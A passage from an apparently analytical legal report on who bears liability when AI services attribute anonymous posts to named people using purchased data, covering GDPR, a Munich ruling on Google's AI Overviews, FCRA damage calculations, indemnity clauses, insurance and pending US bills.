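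Under *Ramirez*, most people in that man's position could not seek damages in US federal court. In Europe, the nurse could claim for distress over a report that the integrator never sold, though the amount may be small. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data can itself be damage, and suggested about €100 in a case about scraped Facebook data. In *Russmedia*, the first court awarded €7,000, but an appeal court overturned the award before the case reached the EU Court of Justice.

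### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

A German court has also applied general personality rights, which resemble defamation law, against an AI company. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a publishing house and a German term for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results, stated that there were signs of fraud, but it had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies.

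LG München I (2026), the regional court that heard the case, granted most of the interim injunction that the publisher and its subsidiary requested. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the AI had organised the answer in its own words and included claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court also considered that Google could have compared the summary with its sources but did not, even after the publisher complained. If the overview were not Google's statement, the court reasoned, the publisher would have nobody to sue over those claims, because they did not appear on the linked websites.

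Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that whoever makes a self-contained false statement is responsible for it, even if readers could disprove it. It added that a summary would be of little use if users had to check all of it. In the Georgia case about the radio host, by contrast, ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI win.

This reasoning fits an attribution well, because an attribution also appears in none of the sources. The court treated the statement as Google's own partly because Google offered the AI to users and partly because only Google could influence its algorithms. In the example, the integrator offers the AI to users, but the provider has more influence over the model. A court would probably start with the integrator, which chose the model and set the cutoff.

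The ruling is an injunction and awards no damages. The court did not apply the GDPR because the claimants were companies. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google planned to challenge the ruling.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while US courts still disagree about whether software is one. A claimant does not have to prove carelessness, and a court can order a company to disclose evidence. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a model provider could be a defendant.

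However, the directive covers only death, personal injury, property damage and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. Its preamble says that privacy infringements, discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves, so the applicant who loses a flat over a wrong name would get nothing under the directive. The nurse could claim for physical injury or a medically recognised psychological illness after the stalker's attack, but, as in the US, it is hard to call a correct name a defect.

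The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist's open-weight model is exempt, while one that a large company releases to attract paying customers may not be.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped more with these claims by making it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, to prove that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so the nurse must otherwise rely on the GDPR and national law.

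### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, whether data counted as personal would have depended on the means a specific organisation was likely to use to identify someone, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject this change because it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

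The change might not have helped the example integrator, which has the means to identify people and uses them. It would have been more useful to companies that supply the integrator with posts or usernames and claim they cannot identify anyone themselves.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would keep the existing definition and add rules on replacing names with codes. Negotiations on the final text must wait until the European Parliament settles its position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects this in February.

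Another part of the Council's text could matter more to the integrator. noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) argues that the text would presume a legitimate interest in processing personal data "in the context of AI". On that reading, an integrator could claim that attribution is lawful because it uses a language model. noyb is a campaign group that opposes the change, and Rudl describes the provision more narrowly, as covering training, with a right to object. A court might also hesitate to let a company avoid the balancing test just by using AI. Still, the final wording could weaken one of the nurse's best arguments without changing the definition of personal data.

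### Settled law and unpaid fines

The GDPR settles several questions that remain open in the US. The integrator needs a legal basis for all 10,000 searches, whatever the customer's purpose. Public posts and property records get no general exemption, and the identified person has a right to be told. That person can claim compensation even if the report never left the company, and does not have to work out which of several responsible companies caused which part of the harm.

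Collecting the money is another matter. Clearview AI, whose web-search assistant is still a prototype, built its facial recognition database from photographs on public websites. European regulators found that it had no legal basis for this:

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
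| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

These fines total €95.7 million. Clearview says that it has no offices or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, accusing Clearview of largely ignoring the regulators. Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 under similar rules, but a tribunal overturned the fine because the company served foreign law enforcement agencies. A higher tribunal reversed that decision on jurisdiction in 2025.

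American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' fines. They are more willing to enforce private damages awards, although a federal statute blocks foreign defamation judgments that do not meet First Amendment standards. An integrator with no European assets could therefore be found liable on every ground discussed in this section and still pay very little.

Clearview's customers are easier for regulators to reach. In 2021, Sweden's regulator fined the country's police authority 2.5 million kronor, roughly €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. A Munich employer that buys reports from the example integrator has a German address and bank account, so the nurse or a regulator may well pursue the employer first.

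## Calculating and dividing the damages: a worked example

The example integrator's largest predictable liability is under the FCRA, provided that its reports to employers and landlords are consumer reports. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance*, a company that wilfully breaks the statute owes each person either their actual damages or between $100 and $1,000, plus their legal costs and any punitive damages the court allows. Under *Civil liability for negligent noncompliance*, a company that breaks it negligently owes only actual damages and legal costs.

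In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that "wilful" includes reckless conduct, but that a company is not reckless if it follows a reasonable, though mistaken, reading of an unclear statute. The integrator's best way to reduce the damages is probably to argue that the law was unclear on whether an attribution service was a consumer reporting agency. That argument would be weaker if the judge in the Eightfold case ruled against the company.

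### The yearly total

At the Hacker News rates, the calculation for employers and landlords has three steps:

1. The service names somebody in 74.3% of searches, so 7,000 searches produce 5,201 reports.
2. It gives a wrong name in 7.4% of searches, so 518 of those reports name the wrong person.
3. At $100 to $1,000 each, 5,201 people could claim $520,100 to $5,201,000.

The total applies only if each report names a different person and the integrator broke a rule affecting all of these people, perhaps by never asking why its customers wanted the reports. If it broke only the accuracy rule, the 4,683 people it named correctly would have little to claim.

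| Scenario | People who recover | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful breach affecting every employer and landlord report | 5,201 | $520,100 to $5,201,000 |
| Same, if the FCRA also covers private searches | 7,430 | $743,000 to $7,430,000 |
| Wilful breach, but only wrongly named people have standing | 518 | $51,800 to $518,000 |
| Negligent breach, if one wrongly named person in ten loses $10,000 | 52 | $520,000 |

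The figures in the last row are invented, but losses of that size do occur. A letter from 38 consumer groups, published by Check My Ads (2026), describes an Uber driver who lost 13 months of income after a background check wrongly reported that her driving licence had been withdrawn. Damages for a negligent breach could therefore be as high as the statutory minimum for a wilful one. They would usually be lower, because each person would have to prove their own loss and few would discover the report.

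The figure in the standing row may be too low. In *Persinger v. Southwest Credit Systems* (2021), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a woman had standing because a debt collector had allegedly obtained her credit information without a permissible purpose. By that reasoning, some correctly named people could sue too.

Punitive damages could far exceed these sums. In *Ramirez*, the appeals court reduced the punitive award to about four times the statutory damages. At the same ratio, punitive damages would raise the integrator's maximum from $5.2 million to $26 million. The FTC can separately seek civil penalties for knowing violations that form a pattern or practice.

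People must sue within two years of discovering a violation and within five years of the violation itself. Most people named by the service would not know about it, so a class action could cover five years of reports, or about 26,000. Statutory damages would then be $2.6 million to $26 million, before any punitive award.

### Adding California's deletion penalties

In the earlier California estimate, ignoring nine deletion requests for 30 days would cost $54,000. But adding that to the FCRA total would count some reports twice, because the Delete Act exempts activity that the FCRA covers.

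If the FCRA covers the employer and landlord searches but not the private ones, only about three of the nine requests would count toward the penalty, making it $18,000. The combined total would then be $538,100 to $5,219,000. If the FCRA covers none of the searches, the integrator would owe the full $54,000 penalty but no FCRA damages. It therefore has a strong financial reason to deny that it is a consumer reporting agency.

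Delay changes the comparison. Ignoring the nine requests for a full year would cost $657,000, more than the minimum FCRA total.

### Comparing liability with the cost of a search

The 7,000 employer and landlord searches would cost $7,000 to $28,000 to run, at $1 to $4 each. Statutory damages for a wilful breach affecting every report would average $74 to $743 per search. Even if only wrongly named people could sue, the average would still be $7 to $74.

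The integrator might still take the risk if it thought a lawsuit was unlikely. Suppose it charges $20 per search and spends $4, not counting staff and purchased records. It would make $112,000 a year from these customers. At the minimum statutory damages, it would break even if it had a 22% chance of losing a class action over each year's reports. At the maximum, it would break even at about 2%. Secrecy lowers the chance of losing a lawsuit, so an integrator that never tells people about its reports may profit from breaking the law.

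### Whether the companies share the bill

Under the GDPR, each responsible company owes the whole loss. American lawyers call this kind of rule joint and several liability, and they call the payer's claim for the others' shares contribution. Many states have limited the rule. In Ohio, a defendant more than 50% at fault generally owes all of the financial loss, while the others owe only their own shares.

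Suppose an Ohio applicant loses $20,000 and wins a negligence claim that the FCRA does not block. A jury puts 60% of the fault on the integrator, 25% on the data seller and 15% on the landlord. The applicant can collect all $20,000 from the integrator, which can then ask the data seller for $5,000 and the landlord for $3,000. If the integrator has no money, the applicant gets only the data seller's and landlord's shares, a total of $8,000.

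FCRA claims work differently because the statute gives each company its own duties. The integrator is liable for inadequate accuracy procedures, and the landlord for failing to send an adverse action notice. The statute does not mention contribution, and most courts that have considered the question have refused to allow it.

*Kay v. First Continental Trading, Inc* (Shadur, 1997) involved a mistake much like the example service's. A screening company, Van Ella, told an employer that Gary Marcus Kay faced a charge over stolen vehicles. The charge was against Gary Stephen Kay, who had a different birth date and address, yet Van Ella's report contained the words "same date of birth" and listed Gary Marcus Kay's. When he sued, Van Ella tried to make the employer share the cost. Shadur refused because Congress had given agencies and users separate duties, and a court should not let an agency shift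 its duties to a customer.

An integrator probably also couldn't claim contribution or indemnity from its model provider under the FCRA. In *Gonzalez v. Harris Ranch Beef Company et al* (O'Neill, 2014), a restaurant owner had allegedly broken an FCRA rule by printing too much card information on receipts, and it blamed the company that supplied its payment system. O'Neill held that the owner could not claim contribution or indemnity under the statute, partly because Congress wrote the FCRA to protect consumers, not the businesses it regulates. But he let the owner add a breach of contract claim against the supplier.

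The main contrary authority is *Yohay v. City of Alexandria Employees Credit Union, Inc* (Kaufman, 1987), a Fourth Circuit decision. Patricia Ryan, a lawyer working for a credit union, used its computer link to get a credit report on her former husband, Stephen Yohay, during a custody dispute. A jury awarded Yohay $10,000 in punitive damages from the credit union, although he had claimed no compensation. The court added $32,411 for his lawyers' fees. Ryan had to reimburse the credit union for everything because she was the "primary" wrongdoer.

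Kaufman relied on a general indemnity rule and did not ask whether Congress had created a right to indemnity in the FCRA. The later decisions seem better reasoned on that point. Even where *Yohay* applies, it would rarely help the integrator, because the integrator chose the cutoff and made the attribution. It might help if the data seller had supplied a false conviction, or if a customer had lied about why they wanted a report.

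The FCRA itself makes anyone who obtains a report under false pretences liable to the agency for its actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater. In *Smith v. Tenant Tracker, Inc.*, a tenant-screening company used this provision against a customer, alleging that he had misused its system and ignored warnings to filter the results. To make the same claim, an integrator would need a record of what the customer had said.

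A settlement by one company may not reduce what another owes. Severson & Werson, a law firm, describes rulings that refused to subtract a co-defendant's settlement from an FCRA award. One court reasoned that double recovery was not a danger without a right to contribution. That reasoning is hard to follow for actual damages, because an applicant who lost $10,000 could collect the full amount from the landlord and again from the integrator.

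### What indemnity clauses cover

Companies can try to settle these questions in advance. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut explained in a case involving Equifax that indemnity moves the whole liability from one party to another, while contribution divides it.

Van Ella had printed an indemnity clause on its reports, under which the customer supposedly agreed to cover damage "arising from misuse of this information". Shadur was willing to assume that three years of regular orders had made the clause part of the contract, but it did not help Van Ella because the employer had used the report to judge an employee, the purpose for which Van Ella had sold it. An integrator with the same wording would lose for the same reason if a landlord turned down a wrongly named applicant.

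Broader wording might not work either. Duane Morris describes a 2026 ruling in a discrimination case, where a company had allegedly told staffing firms not to refer qualified women and then sought indemnity for its own liability. The court refused to enforce the indemnity clause on public policy grounds. The FCRA is a different statute, but a court could object for the same reason if an integrator asked employers to pay for its own wilful violations.

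Data sellers usually make the customer bear the risk. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' standard customer agreement, which government bodies have published with their own contracts, makes the customer cover claims arising from its use of LexisNexis data. The customer must also cover claims arising from use by anyone who receives the data through it, so the integrator in this example would be promising to pay for the conduct of the employers and landlords it serves.

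A large buyer can negotiate better terms. Courthouse News reports that a 2008 agreement with Equifax required LexisNexis to provide the "status" of court judgments. After a consumer sued Equifax over such a judgment, Equifax demanded indemnity and then sued LexisNexis, saying it had received no answer. An integrator would want a similar promise that criminal records include dismissals, but a small customer may have to accept the standard terms.

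In its November 2023 business terms, the model provider OpenAI required customers to cover third-party claims over the customers' own applications and content, and over any use that broke OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's own indemnity covered intellectual property claims, which would not include a claim over a wrong attribution. The terms also generally limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Later versions may differ.

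Suppose the 518 wrongly named people win $1,000 each, or $518,000. The integrator cannot get contribution from its customers, and the data seller's records were correct for the people named. If the integrator spent $40,000 on the model and proved that the provider had broken their contract, a similar limit would cap its recovery at $40,000. The integrator would then bear at least the remaining $478,000.

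### When the integrator cannot pay

Suppose the integrator has $60,000 left after paying secured lenders and the costs of bankruptcy. It owes the class $518,000 and other creditors $82,000. Before legal fees, each creditor would get 10% of what it is owed, so a person awarded $1,000 would receive $100.

The integrator's indemnity promises would lose value at the same time. If the nurse successfully sued the data seller, the seller would have to pay the nurse in full and then join the integrator's other creditors to recover the money. A data seller that depends on such a promise should check that the integrator has insurance or assets to cover it.

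Insurance may leave much of the award uncovered. The standard American general liability policy has excluded FCRA violations since 2013, and since January 2026 insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI. An errors and omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes, is a better fit if it has no similar exclusions, but defence costs often reduce the amount available for damages. If $600,000 of a $1 million policy went to defending the case, $400,000 would remain for the $518,000 award. Some states, including California and New York, also prohibit insurance for punitive damages.

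The Consumer Data Industry Association's *Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) Civil Liability Reform* says that unlimited class damages make errors and omissions insurance hard to get. The association, which represents credit bureaus and background screeners, argues that smaller firms without this insurance often sell out to larger competitors.

### The dispute over caps

The association wants Congress to limit FCRA class actions. It objects that lawyers can seek $1,000 for each of many thousands of people who suffered no harm, and that defence costs push companies to settle weak cases. In the settlements it cites, class members received $9 to $2,100 and their lawyers received $200,000 to $28.5 million. It counts 8,369 FCRA lawsuits in 2025, 37.4% more than in 2024.

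The example supports part of this argument, because a company could owe $5.2 million for a set of reports even though 90% of them were accurate and no one had proved a financial loss. Smith (2026), the association's president, says other financial laws preserve accountability while limiting class damages.

The consumer groups answer that errors can cause serious harm. Their letter describes a veteran who had sold his house but could not complete the purchase of a new one because Equifax had mixed his credit file with that of a man with a similar name. He spent months in a motel. The letter also notes that the CFPB received 5.8 million complaints about consumer reporting in 2025, up from 2.7 million in 2024. The industry cites this growth as a sign of worsening litigation, while the consumer groups cite it as a sign of worsening service. The totals do not show how many complaints were justified.

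The industry's bill is H.R. 5775, the FCRA Liability Harmonization Act, which Representative Barry Loudermilk introduced in October 2025. The House Financial Services Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5775* (2026) would limit a class's total recovery to $500,000 or 1% of the company's net worth, whichever is less. It would also limit legal costs and fees to $100,000 or 40% of the damages, whichever is less.

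If the example integrator were worth $1 million, the class could recover at most $10,000, or $1.92 for each of its 5,201 members. With the maximum fees, the company would owe $14,000, which is no more than the cost of running 7,000 searches. A company with no net worth would owe the class nothing.

As the association says, the cap "applies only to class actions" and leaves damages in individual cases unchanged. But the committee's text also abolishes punitive damages and limits legal fees in individual lawsuits. The American Fintech Council's *Joint Industry Letter in Support of FCRA Litigation Reform* (2025), which also supports the bill, explicitly lists the end of punitive damages among its changes.

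The comparison with other laws is also incomplete. *15 USC 1693m*, part of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, caps statutory damages at the same $500,000 or 1% of net worth, but people can still recover their actual losses in addition. H.R. 5775 would include those losses in the cap, so the consumer groups are right that it limits damages more than the law it supposedly copies.

The wording on negligent breaches seems to contain a mistake. It lists the capped legal costs and fees as another upper limit on what the class itself can recover. Under a literal reading, a class with $500,000 in actual losses could receive at most $100,000, and less if its legal costs and fees were lower than that.

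H.R. 8141, the Fair Credit Reporting Reseller Accuracy Act, concerns companies that combine data from other consumer reporting agencies but keep no database of their own for producing new reports. The House Financial Services Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8141* (2026) would expressly require these companies to use reasonable accuracy procedures. It would also protect them from all FCRA liability if they "accurately" passed on information from another agency.

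The consumer groups argue that courts already apply the accuracy duty to resellers, so the bill's real change is the immunity. They cite a reseller that included a grandmother's debts in her grandchild's report, although the accounts showed birth years of 1938 and 1987. Under the bill, such a company could reply that it had copied the data correctly.

The integrator in the example would get no protection for its own attributions, because it did not obtain them from another agency. But it could set up a separate company to run the model and buy the names from it. If the new company counted as a consumer reporting agency and the integrator as a reseller, the integrator might be immune from liability for accurately passing on a wrong name. The new company would remain liable, but it might have no assets.

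On June 30, 2026, the committee approved H.R. 5775 by 27 votes to 23 and H.R. 8141 by voice vote, according to America's Credit Unions' *No NDAA vote this week, HFSC clears anti-fraud bills*. H.R. 8141 went to the full House on September 1, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Fair Credit Reporting Reseller Accuracy Act* (2026). Neither bill appears to have had a floor vote by early December. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

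### Records worth keeping

Under current law, a company's records may determine whether it pays the minimum, the maximum or nothing. They could also support a contract claim against a supplier.

| Record | Who should keep it | What it could help prove |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity, stated purpose and certifications | Integrator | Whether the sale was lawful and whether the customer lied |
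| Original posts, model version, instructions, answer, confidence score and cutoff | Integrator | How the service reached the name |
| Details that conflicted with the match | Integrator | Whether it ignored a warning such as Kay's birth date |
| Query for personal records and the unedited reply | Integrator and data seller | Which company attached the wrong record |
| Finished report, delivery time and recipient | Integrator and customer | Whether anyone outside the company received it |
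| Accuracy tests on accounts like those customers submit | Integrator | Whether the cutoff was reasonable |
| Complaints, warnings and suspended accounts | Model provider and data seller | What the company knew about misuse |
| Disputes, deletion requests and responses | Integrator and data seller | Whether it acted on time |
| Reason for the decision and notices sent | Employer or landlord | Whether the report caused the loss |
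| Contracts and insurance policies in force at the time | All of them | Who promised to pay |

People may have up to five years to sue, so a company should keep these records for slightly longer. It should store them separately from the data it sells and restrict access. A deletion request may require the company to delete some of them sooner, so it needs to check which ones it may lawfully keep for a legal defence.

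Good records can also hurt the company that keeps them. If the integrator's own tests showed that one name in ten was wrong, and its managers rejected a stricter cutoff because it would reduce sales, those documents could turn a negligence case into a wilful one.

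## Where liability should fall

In the worked example, the integrator owed most of the damages, and the people it had named bore whatever it could not pay. Nobody designed that result, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability among the companies that supply the data, the model and the finished application.

### How to choose who pays

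The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For wrong names, that is probably the integrator. Suppose it charges $20 for each name it supplies. At the matching test's rates, raising its cutoff from 90% precision to 99% would mean 1,464 fewer sales a year, or about $29,000 in lost revenue. It would also prevent about 554 wrong names, at a cost of roughly $53 each.

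If one in ten wrongly named people loses $10,000, as assumed earlier, each wrong name causes an average loss of $1,000, so the stricter cutoff is well worth its cost. But an integrator that cared only about money would adopt it only if it expected to pay for at least one in every 19 wrong names.

The cutoff does not protect the nurse, whose stalker received the right name. The easiest precaution in that case is to leave out the home address or refuse to sell to strangers, and the data seller can do either just as well as the integrator can.

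In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested holding liable whoever is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. Making the comparison requires knowing what the report is for. Many people would also say that whoever profits from a risk should pay for it. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that liability deters poorly when a company's assets are smaller than the harm it can cause. For example, an integrator with $60,000 in assets has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss above $60,000.

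| | Data seller | Integrator | Model provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest precaution | Vet buyers | Stricter cutoff, no home addresses | Refuse to identify private people | Check the report before acting |
| Knows the use? | Only if the integrator reveals it | Can ask | Rarely | Yes |
| Profits from | Record fees | Report sales | Model fees | The decision or search |
| Can pay? | Often | Often not | Usually | Employers often, stalkers rarely |

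Liability can also discourage worthwhile searches. A reporter may need to find out who runs a disinformation account, a bank may be checking a suspected fraud, and a family may be looking for a missing relative. Readers benefit from the reporter's work without paying the integrator for the search, so the price the integrator charges understates the search's value. Strict liability, under which even a careful integrator pays for harm, would therefore prevent some of these searches. A negligence rule would prevent fewer because a careful integrator owes nothing.

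### The data seller

Posts may reveal that someone is a nurse near Dayton, but they rarely contain a house number or an unlisted phone number. Data sellers control access to many of these details. One seller can supply many integrators, so requiring sellers to vet their buyers would reach small services that regulators don't know about.

In a well-known argument for strict liability, Danielle Citron's *Reservoirs of Danger* (2007) compares databases of sensitive personal information to the reservoir in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case. The reservoir's owner had to pay for flooding a neighbour's mine even though he had not been careless. People in a database can do little to protect themselves, while its operator profits from it and can learn about the risks. The Markup's *Following Markup investigation, Congress finds data brokers cost consumers tens of billions* (2026) reports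 a congressional estimate that data broker breaches have cost consumers $20 billion in identity theft.

Citron was writing about leaks. In a sale, the buyer may have a good reason for wanting the record, although the fact that the sale is deliberate might seem to strengthen the case for liability. A bank checking for fraud can send a data seller almost the same query as the example integrator, and strict liability would raise the price of both queries.

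Charging the data seller for wrong names would also achieve little, because its records may be accurate and it cannot see the posts.

The NCLC's plan to replace the withdrawn CFPB rule with state laws is narrower, because a seller would pay only for breaking a specific duty. The NCLC cites an estimate that the industry was worth nearly $289 billion in 2024, so it could probably afford this.

### The integrator

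Alicia Solow-Niederman argues in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022) that privacy law focuses on the relationship between a person and the company that collects their data, and so misses the companies that use machine learning to draw new conclusions from data, including data about other people. On that view, the integrator is the natural defendant because it chooses what to combine, how much uncertainty to accept and whom to serve.

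Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a standard for such companies in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), which concerns European law. Before drawing a high-risk inference, such as one that could damage someone's reputation and is hard to verify, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision
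3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. An integrator that identifies anonymous posters for employers would struggle with all three points, especially the last if it had tested its model only on people who were easy to find. An investigator tracing a fraudulent seller's account could answer the first two quite easily. The standard therefore allows some lawful uses that a ban on attribution would prohibit.

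Integrators can be small and easy to replace, which weakens this position. A founder could close one company after a judgment and start another with the same software. Legislators could require integrators to carry insurance, but insurers have been adding exclusions for this kind of claim. A rule aimed at integrators would also encourage companies to sell connectors instead.

### The model provider

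A hosted provider can change one model and affect every service built on it. It could make the model abstain more often or refuse to identify private individuals. It can also usually pay a judgment.

Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 for strict liability for harm from advanced AI systems, mainly because of catastrophic risks. Advocacy groups make a broader case. The Center for Humane Technology argues in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* that accountability belongs with "the AI companies themselves". The head of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, says in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* that victims should be able to go to court as they can over any other product. As discussed earlier, the existing routes to holding a provider liable are narrow.

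The example service pays its provider at most $40,000 a year. If the provider owed $1,000 for each of the service's 740 wrong names, it would lose about $700,000 on this one customer and would soon close the account. Supporters of provider liability would consider the closure a success.

But a provider cannot easily tell a reporter from a stalker when both submit the same posts and ask who wrote them. A provider facing large damages would probably refuse both. Safeguards on hosted models would also push determined customers towards open-weight models.

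### The customer

Customers know why they want a report, and their own actions cause much of the harm, as when a landlord rejects an applicant or a stalker follows a nurse home. Much of the industry already puts responsibility on customers, including LexisNexis in its indemnity clause and Workday in its defence.

This works fairly well for employers and landlords, who usually have assets and a reputation to protect. Before rejecting an applicant, they can also ask about the posts. It works badly for stalkers, because a damages award is unlikely to deter someone prepared to commit a violent crime, and they may have no money to pay it.

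Even an honest landlord can't easily judge an attribution, because the integrator keeps the rejected candidates and the confidence score. If only customers were liable, integrators could sell inaccurate reports without paying for the consequences. Applicants would also have to discover that a report existed before they could sue anyone.

### Shared liability

Drawing on Shavell's work, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party left without liability will invest too little in preventing it. The example service has several such parties. Only the integrator can set the cutoff, but the data seller can vet the integrator, and the employer can question the applicant.

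The European rule, under which each responsible company owes the whole loss, matters most when one of them is insolvent. In the earlier Ohio example, an applicant who had lost $20,000 got only $8,000 because the integrator could not pay its 60% share. Under the European rule, the data seller and the landlord would cover the missing $12,000. If they divided that amount in proportion to their fault, the data seller would pay $12,500 in total and the landlord $7,500.

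The data seller could fairly complain that it was 25% at fault but paid 62.5% of the loss. However, that risk would give it a strong reason to ask for proof of insurance before licensing records to another small integrator. The drawback is that it might ask the same of a local newspaper or a charity that traces missing people, and turn them away if they had none. Lawsuits between the companies would also add costs without giving the applicant anything more.

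### No new liability

In a 2000 article, Eugene Volokh argued that a right to control information about yourself is in effect a right to stop other people from speaking about you. Jane Bambauer's *Is Data Speech?* (2014) made a related argument, defending free speech protection for collecting and using data. The people-search companies suing Connecticut take a similar view, and FTC chairman Ferguson would let companies sell conclusions drawn from lawfully obtained facts.

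Opponents of a new rule against combining public facts point out that stalking, defamation and many kinds of discrimination are already unlawful. They argue that the rule would burden reporters and the families of missing people in order to stop misconduct the law already forbids. This is a serious argument when the report is correct and the customer has an ordinary reason for buying it.

The Trump administration also prefers to rely on the courts, though mainly for questions of AI safety. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits in place of new rules, and that experts doubt whether US law covers AI agents that cause harm by themselves. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes a dispute over who pays as the expected result.

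Existing law leaves similar gaps, which mattered less when investigating people was expensive. An Ohio court might not recognise a broker's duty to the stalked nurse, and the FCRA may not apply to an employer that runs its own search.

### Three cases that separate the positions

In the first case, an employer downloads an open-weight model, uses it to infer a name, and looks up that name in a licensed database. In the second, a landlord asks a general assistant to identify an account, and the assistant uses only the open web. In the third, an American integrator with a hosted model buys addresses from a foreign data seller that has no US assets.

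| Who is liable | Open-weight model, licensed database | Assistant, open web only | Foreign data seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data seller | Works, if it should have vetted the employer | No data seller, except perhaps a people-search site whose page the assistant used | A judgment would be hard to collect |
| Integrator | Works only if the employer counts as its own integrator | Works, because the provider acts as integrator | Works, if the integrator can pay |
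| Model provider | Very difficult after release | Works | Works |
| Customer | Works, if the applicant finds out | Works, if the applicant finds out | Same, but a stalker may be unable to pay |
| Shared | Data seller and employer | Provider and landlord | Integrator, provider and customer |
| No new liability | Probably no FCRA claim against the employer for its own search | Defamation, if the name is wrong | Existing claims against the integrator |

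Holding only the data seller liable fails in two of the three cases, and holding only the provider liable fails in the first. If the customer is liable, there is always a defendant, but often one the victim cannot identify. Shared liability seems the best starting point because it is the only rule that always leaves a reachable defendant with some control over the harm.

Liability should probably depend on what each company did in each search, whatever it calls itself. Anyone who makes an attribution and sells or acts on it should have to take reasonable care that it is accurate. Anyone who supplies an address should have to take reasonable care over who receives it. A provider that only rents out a model should become liable once it knows, or clearly ought to know, what its customer is doing.

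That leaves the foreign data seller's share in the third case. It is fairer for the integrator to cover this share than for the nurse to lose it, because the integrator chose the seller and could have chosen an American one or asked for a deposit. The provider and customer had no say.

A negligence standard would protect careful reporters and fraud investigators, although journalism on matters of public concern would need the stronger free speech protection discussed earlier. As a simple precaution, a service looking for missing people could forward the family's message to the person it finds and let that person decide whether to reply. The family would learn that their relative was alive, and an abusive former partner posing as family would not get an address.

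### What Congress is considering

No federal bill appears to deal specifically with AI inference combined with purchased data, but several proposals would affect it. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have also introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

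The main privacy bill is the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (SECURE Data Act), which Representative John Joyce introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026.

| Proposal | Who would have duties or liability | Closest position |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers, with deployers as a backstop | Model provider |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | Shared |
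| CLAIM Act | Developers | Model provider |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents, for hacking | Shared, for one kind of harm |
| SECURE Data Act | Larger companies that control personal data, including data brokers | Data seller, but with weak remedies |

#### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would fill a large gap in product liability because its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury. The applicant who lost a flat could sue without a physical injury. In a design claim, they would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design, such as a stricter cutoff, would have reduced the risk.

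The bill calls whoever creates an AI system a developer and whoever uses it a deployer. A court would have to dismiss a deployer from a case if it had neither misused nor substantially modified the system, as long as the developer was also in the case and could pay. The integrator might therefore try to shift liability to its model provider.

That could easily fail. The bill's definition of an AI system covers almost any software that uses computation to help make predictions or decisions. The integrator's own attribution service seems to fit, which would make the integrator a developer too. A deployer is also liable as a developer if it intentionally uses a system contrary to its intended use and that misuse causes the harm. A provider whose policy bans profiling could use this rule to shift liability to an integrator that ignored the ban.

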